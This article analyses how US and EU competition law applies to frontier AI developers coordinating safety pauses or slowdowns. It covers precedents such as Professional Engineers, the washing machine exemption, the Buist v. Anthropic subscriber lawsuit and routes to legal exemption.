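A promise that one firm makes alone can become an agreement when the firm carries it out. In its Charter, OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that rival and assist it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist the rival without the rival's consent. Felstead therefore thinks that carrying out the promise might be an illegal agreement to restrict output, although the Charter is too vague to show when the promise would apply.

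### Parallel conduct and public signals

Several developers may slow down at the same time without having agreed to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), subscribers accused the big regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The US Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company had its own reasons not to expand. The European Court of Justice similarly held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

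AI developers may get less protection from these rulings than they expect. When a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same, American courts treat that as evidence of an agreement. Supporters of pacing argue that slowing down alone would hurt any company too much. If several developers adopted the "common limits" that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, a plaintiff could use this argument against them. A developer would be safer if it could show its own reason for slowing down, such as a security breach or a failed safety test.

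Rivals can also form an agreement without speaking to one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. It asked them, among other things, to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for admission to their major films. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan needed all of them to take part.

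An essay on a public website reaches every rival too, but its readers also include legislators. The *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case, allows American companies to lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. Amodei's call for legislation is therefore safe. A call for rivals to slow down before any legislation passes is harder to defend.

The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, because section 5 of the FTC Act does not require an agreement. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a conference call with investors to offer its main rival an end to their price war. In Europe, 14 container shipping companies promised in 2016 to change how they announced price rises. The European Commission had objected that the announcements were of little use to customers and let the companies test one another's intentions.

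Both cases concerned prices. A developer could more easily justify announcing safety precautions, because customers and governments have obvious uses for that information. The riskiest announcement would be an offer to slow down if particular rivals do, which resembles what Valassis told its investors.

### Exchanging information

American courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks developers are unlikely to face serious antitrust trouble for testing one another's models, reporting safety incidents to one another or building models together for safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though they have disclosed few details of how.

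The risk rises when companies exchange information about prices, launch dates or product plans. Tests of a rival's model do the most good before its release, but access to an unreleased model may indirectly reveal some of this information.

Passing the information through an embedded evaluator could reduce the risk. But using an intermediary is no defence if the underlying agreement is illegal, as in the cartonboard cartel, which also used one.

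European law is stricter about future plans. The Commission can treat an exchange of such plans as a restriction "by object", meaning it need not prove any effect on the market. The Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting between competitors can be enough.

American companies have had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines they had issued in 2000. The agencies were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Chamber, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should cover, and several wanted the old safe harbours back. One said the law on sharing information had become less clear without them.

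The safe harbours would have given little protection to an agreement to slow down. Felstead explains that one covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Two frontier developers might have qualified under the second, but a group that included all the leading ones would not have. Neither safe harbour applied to agreements that were illegal per se.

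### An agreed safety standard

Competitors often write technical standards together, and American courts usually judge these under the rule of reason. A good safety standard can increase competition by making products easier to compare and by letting a small company show that its product is as safe as a famous one.

Companies can also use a standard to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a private association wrote the electrical code that many American states and cities adopted. A maker of plastic pipes for protecting electrical wiring in buildings proposed that the code approve them. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390.

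Allied Tube, the largest of the steel pipe makers, argued that it was only trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, but only if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure stops members from biasing the result in their own commercial interest.

This matters for the White House accord, whose signatories are all large companies and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they required an audit that only a large company could afford, or a precaution that is impossible for open-weight models, smaller developers would have a complaint much like the plastic pipe maker's. The signatories would be in a stronger position if outside experts wrote the standard and any developer could take part.

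They would also have to be careful about how they enforced the standard. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that a trade association had unfairly refused to approve its product and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed as a per se claim. AI companies that also rent out computing power would run a similar risk if they jointly refused to serve developers who had not adopted their standard.

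Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, a standard does not normally restrict competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A separate chapter covers sustainability agreements, with aims such as cutting pollution and protecting human rights, but it is unclear whether AI safety would count. Companies that agree on a sustainability standard must remain free to exceed it, which the car makers in the AdBlue case had agreed not to do.

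### An agreed slowdown in American law

In the second version of coordinated pausing, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, notify one another of failures, and pause when any model fails. Felstead sees a considerable risk in this, because American courts ordinarily treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal per se. A court that applied this rule would not consider the reasons for the pause. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se offences as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

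In the third version, each developer signs a separate agreement with the same auditor rather than a contract with its rivals. Each promises to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model, including its own, has failed a test. The effect on output is much the same, since one company's failed test stops other companies' work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.

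AI developers could also argue that courts know too little about joint restraint to condemn it automatically. The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar industry. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams need some common rules to play at all. The comparison with AI is strained because developers already sell models without any agreement to slow down. The NCAA also lost its case, even under the rule of reason.

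Developers could easily weaken their legal position by adding other terms to their agreement. Felstead gives the example of two companies that set a minimum price for their safest models in order to fund safety research. That would be price fixing, whatever they did with the money. If one company agreed to serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing up the market.

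### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

Joint restraint might be illegal even if it escapes the per se rule. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings dangerous.

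The Supreme Court rejected the argument. The trial court had made no findings about the danger, and the justices thought none were necessary. Even under the rule of reason, a court cannot accept a defence that competition itself is bad, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The justices added that many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can hurt people if made badly, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the statute.

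Developers make a similar case for pacing when they say that competition pushes them to move faster than is safe and that they need to agree to compete less. The better their evidence of danger, the more clearly they are making the argument the Supreme Court rejected in 1978, that competition itself is unsafe. The Court took the same position again in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), noting that it had repeatedly refused to excuse restraints on the ground that they served important social goals.

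Developers have a partial answer. The engineers had stopped price competition altogether, whereas developers that agreed on a narrow safety standard would still compete on price, speed and quality. Safety is also part of a product's quality, so a standard that stops AI agents from deleting customers' files gives customers a better product, and they may buy more of it. *Allied Tube* supports this kind of argument, and the 1978 ruling left room for professional rules that promote competition.

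The answer is weaker for the worst dangers, because American courts normally look for benefits in the market where competition suffered, and someone who dies in a biological attack may never have bought an AI subscription. It is also stronger for a rule about how models are tested than for a limit on how capable they can be. A court might well approve an agreement not to release a model until it passes a test, but it would be much harder to persuade if the companies had agreed to improve their models at half speed.

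### Article 101(3) and the washing machine agreement

European companies can defend an agreement that restricts competition by proving it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). The best precedent for AI developers is probably the Commission's 1999 decision on washing machines. Nearly all the manufacturers selling in Europe had agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition but exempted it. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines, and that buyers would recover that cost through lower electricity bills.

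A slowdown in AI would have to meet the same conditions:

1. **It must contribute to technical or economic progress.** Delaying better models looks like the opposite. The developers would have to show that the time produced safer models, with evidence more specific than a general fear of disaster.
2. **Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit.** The 2023 guidelines allow companies to count benefits to society if the people who gain largely overlap with the product's buyers. That should help, since AI subscribers would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe along with everyone else.
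3. **The restriction must be indispensable.** The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The developers would have to explain why obeying that law and acting individually were not enough.
4. **Competition must survive.** An agreement can cover a whole industry if its members still compete strongly on something important. Developers could still compete on price and reliability, but capability is a large part of what customers pay for.

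The second condition may be easier to meet than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and a new model would be worth 10% more to them, or $2 a month. A six-week delay costs them about $2.76. If they would value avoiding a catastrophe at $1 million, the delay leaves them better off if it reduces the chance of one by more than about three in a million.

But nobody can measure a change that small. The washing machine makers could calculate how much electricity their agreement would save, while AI developers would rely on a forecast that experts dispute. The developers would also have to judge for themselves whether they qualified for an exemption. European companies have not been able to apply for a formal one in advance since 2004, though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance.

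European law has another, narrower exception for restrictions that serve a legitimate aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it served the proper practice of law. In 2023 the court confirmed that the exception does not cover restrictions by object. An agreement to limit technical development is probably a restriction by object, so Article 101(3) would be the only defence left.

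### A slowdown required by government

In the fourth version of coordinated pausing, a law or regulation requires developers to pause. Felstead concludes that complying would not violate antitrust law. Developers would be in the same position as the cigarette makers after Congress wrote their offer to stop broadcast advertising into law.

Official encouragement does not protect companies from antitrust liability the way a legal requirement can. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies defended a price-fixing scheme partly by arguing that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court ruled that officials could not grant immunity this way, because Congress had specified how companies could get it.

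The White House accord would not protect its signatories from competition law either if they used their meetings to agree on a slower pace. Although President Trump signed it, the accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

An American state could authorise a slowdown, but the companies would be immune from federal antitrust law only if the state clearly stated that it meant to limit competition and actively supervised their conduct. European courts are stricter and excuse companies only when the law leaves them no room for independent choice. An American exemption that merely allowed developers to coordinate would therefore not protect them in Europe.

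### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, the first known test of these rules on AI pacing, in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent all paid US subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, and seek an injunction and three times their losses.

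The complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The subscribers say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account:

- On 12 September, Amodei published his essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded in agreement the same day.
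- On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption.
- On 15 September, Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

The subscribers do not allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake. After *Professional Engineers*, they don't need to.

They do need to prove an agreement. Their best precedent is *Interstate Circuit*, since Amodei publicly invited his rivals to act together and each knew the others had seen the invitation. But the film distributors complied with specific terms, whereas the AI executives praised a general idea without committing their companies to a particular limit. Lehane's statement is the most useful evidence because it describes actual joint work, though that work may have been lawful if it was about testing and security.

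The subscribers also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The request is weak evidence of an agreement, because a careful company would ask before coordinating. If a court gave it much weight, companies would unfortunately have a reason not to ask. Altman's decision to proceed without an exemption helps the subscribers somewhat more, but he may have honestly believed that the planned work was legal.

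Harm may be even harder to prove. The subscribers argue that slower progress reduces what they get for their money (Fortune). They sued six days after the alleged agreement, before a slowdown could have affected any product they used. Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models in November. To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without an agreement, which nobody can observe.

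If the six-week delay in the earlier illustration affected 10 million subscribers, they would lose about $28 million in total, and treble damages would be about $83 million. If the agreement delayed better models by only three days, treble damages would be about $6 million. For companies of this size, litigation costs and the disclosure of internal documents might matter more than the damages. An injunction could matter most, and subscribers would need to show only a threatened loss to get one.

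No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The companies' best response is probably to ask the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*, arguing that shared enthusiasm for an idea is not a conspiracy. If the judge refuses, the subscribers could demand the companies' emails, which would show what Lehane's several weeks of work involved.

### Routes to legal protection

Developers have several ways to reduce these risks, but most protect joint research better than a slowdown:

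| Route | Who grants it | What it provides | Could it cover a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | A statement of whether it currently intends to sue | Yes, but private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Research joint-venture law | Already in force | The rule of reason, and single damages for ventures that notify the agencies | Probably not |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president, with the attorney general's approval | A legal defence for companies that follow the agreement | Possibly, if it serves national defence |
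| New statute | Congress | Whatever Congress decides | Yes |

The simplest option is a business review, in which a company describes its plan and the Justice Department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking because a refusal to say would leave them more exposed than before. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intention and would not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or a later administration.

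The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects companies that do research together. Courts must judge their venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies have notified the agencies, they can limit damages to the actual loss, which in the earlier example is $28 million instead of $83 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on safety tests. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of members' products, and it generally excludes limits on their other research. Felstead proposes an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

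Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The president can consult an industry and approve a voluntary agreement that helps national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used this law to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. A president could use it to allow an AI slowdown without waiting for Congress if they thought that rapid progress threatened national security, but they would not do so if they thought that a slowdown would help China.

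Congress could also pass a new exemption. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Felstead favours the Law Reform Institute's similar proposal, which would exempt information and assistance that companies exchange to prevent, investigate or mitigate risks from frontier models. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The proposal would clearly help companies warn one another about a dangerous model, but it is much less clear whether "assistance" includes a promise to stop training.

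### The dispute over a waiver

According to Fortune, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". No such general waiver exists in American law. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing, as *Buist* showed within a week.

Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, and companies can do much of that alone or through lawful joint research. Amodei had said that only some forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and limits on the rate of progress are the clearest example.

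By October the request had grown, and AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

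Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests could be consistent, since a company might want permission to coordinate until a law passes. But a company that got its exemption first would have less reason to keep pushing for the law.

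Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a "ruse". They suggest a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is more sympathetic to the companies but also doubts that they need a waiver for everything they want to do. Miller argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

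In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts about an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that regulation before release would be better than any agreement between companies, because the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

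The panel disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. One member trusted the rule of reason to permit legitimate cooperation. Another objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against competition, and that the agencies have no expertise in doing so. This expert also warned that if they accepted safety as a justification, other industries would soon ask them to accept other social goals. The expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily if it turns out badly.

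That preference makes sense for joint testing and information sharing, where companies mostly need reassurance that they are already within the law. It works less well for a slowdown. If the second expert is right about *Professional Engineers*, agency guidance cannot make an agreed slowdown legal, and a developer that relied on that guidance could still lose a lawsuit brought by its own subscribers.
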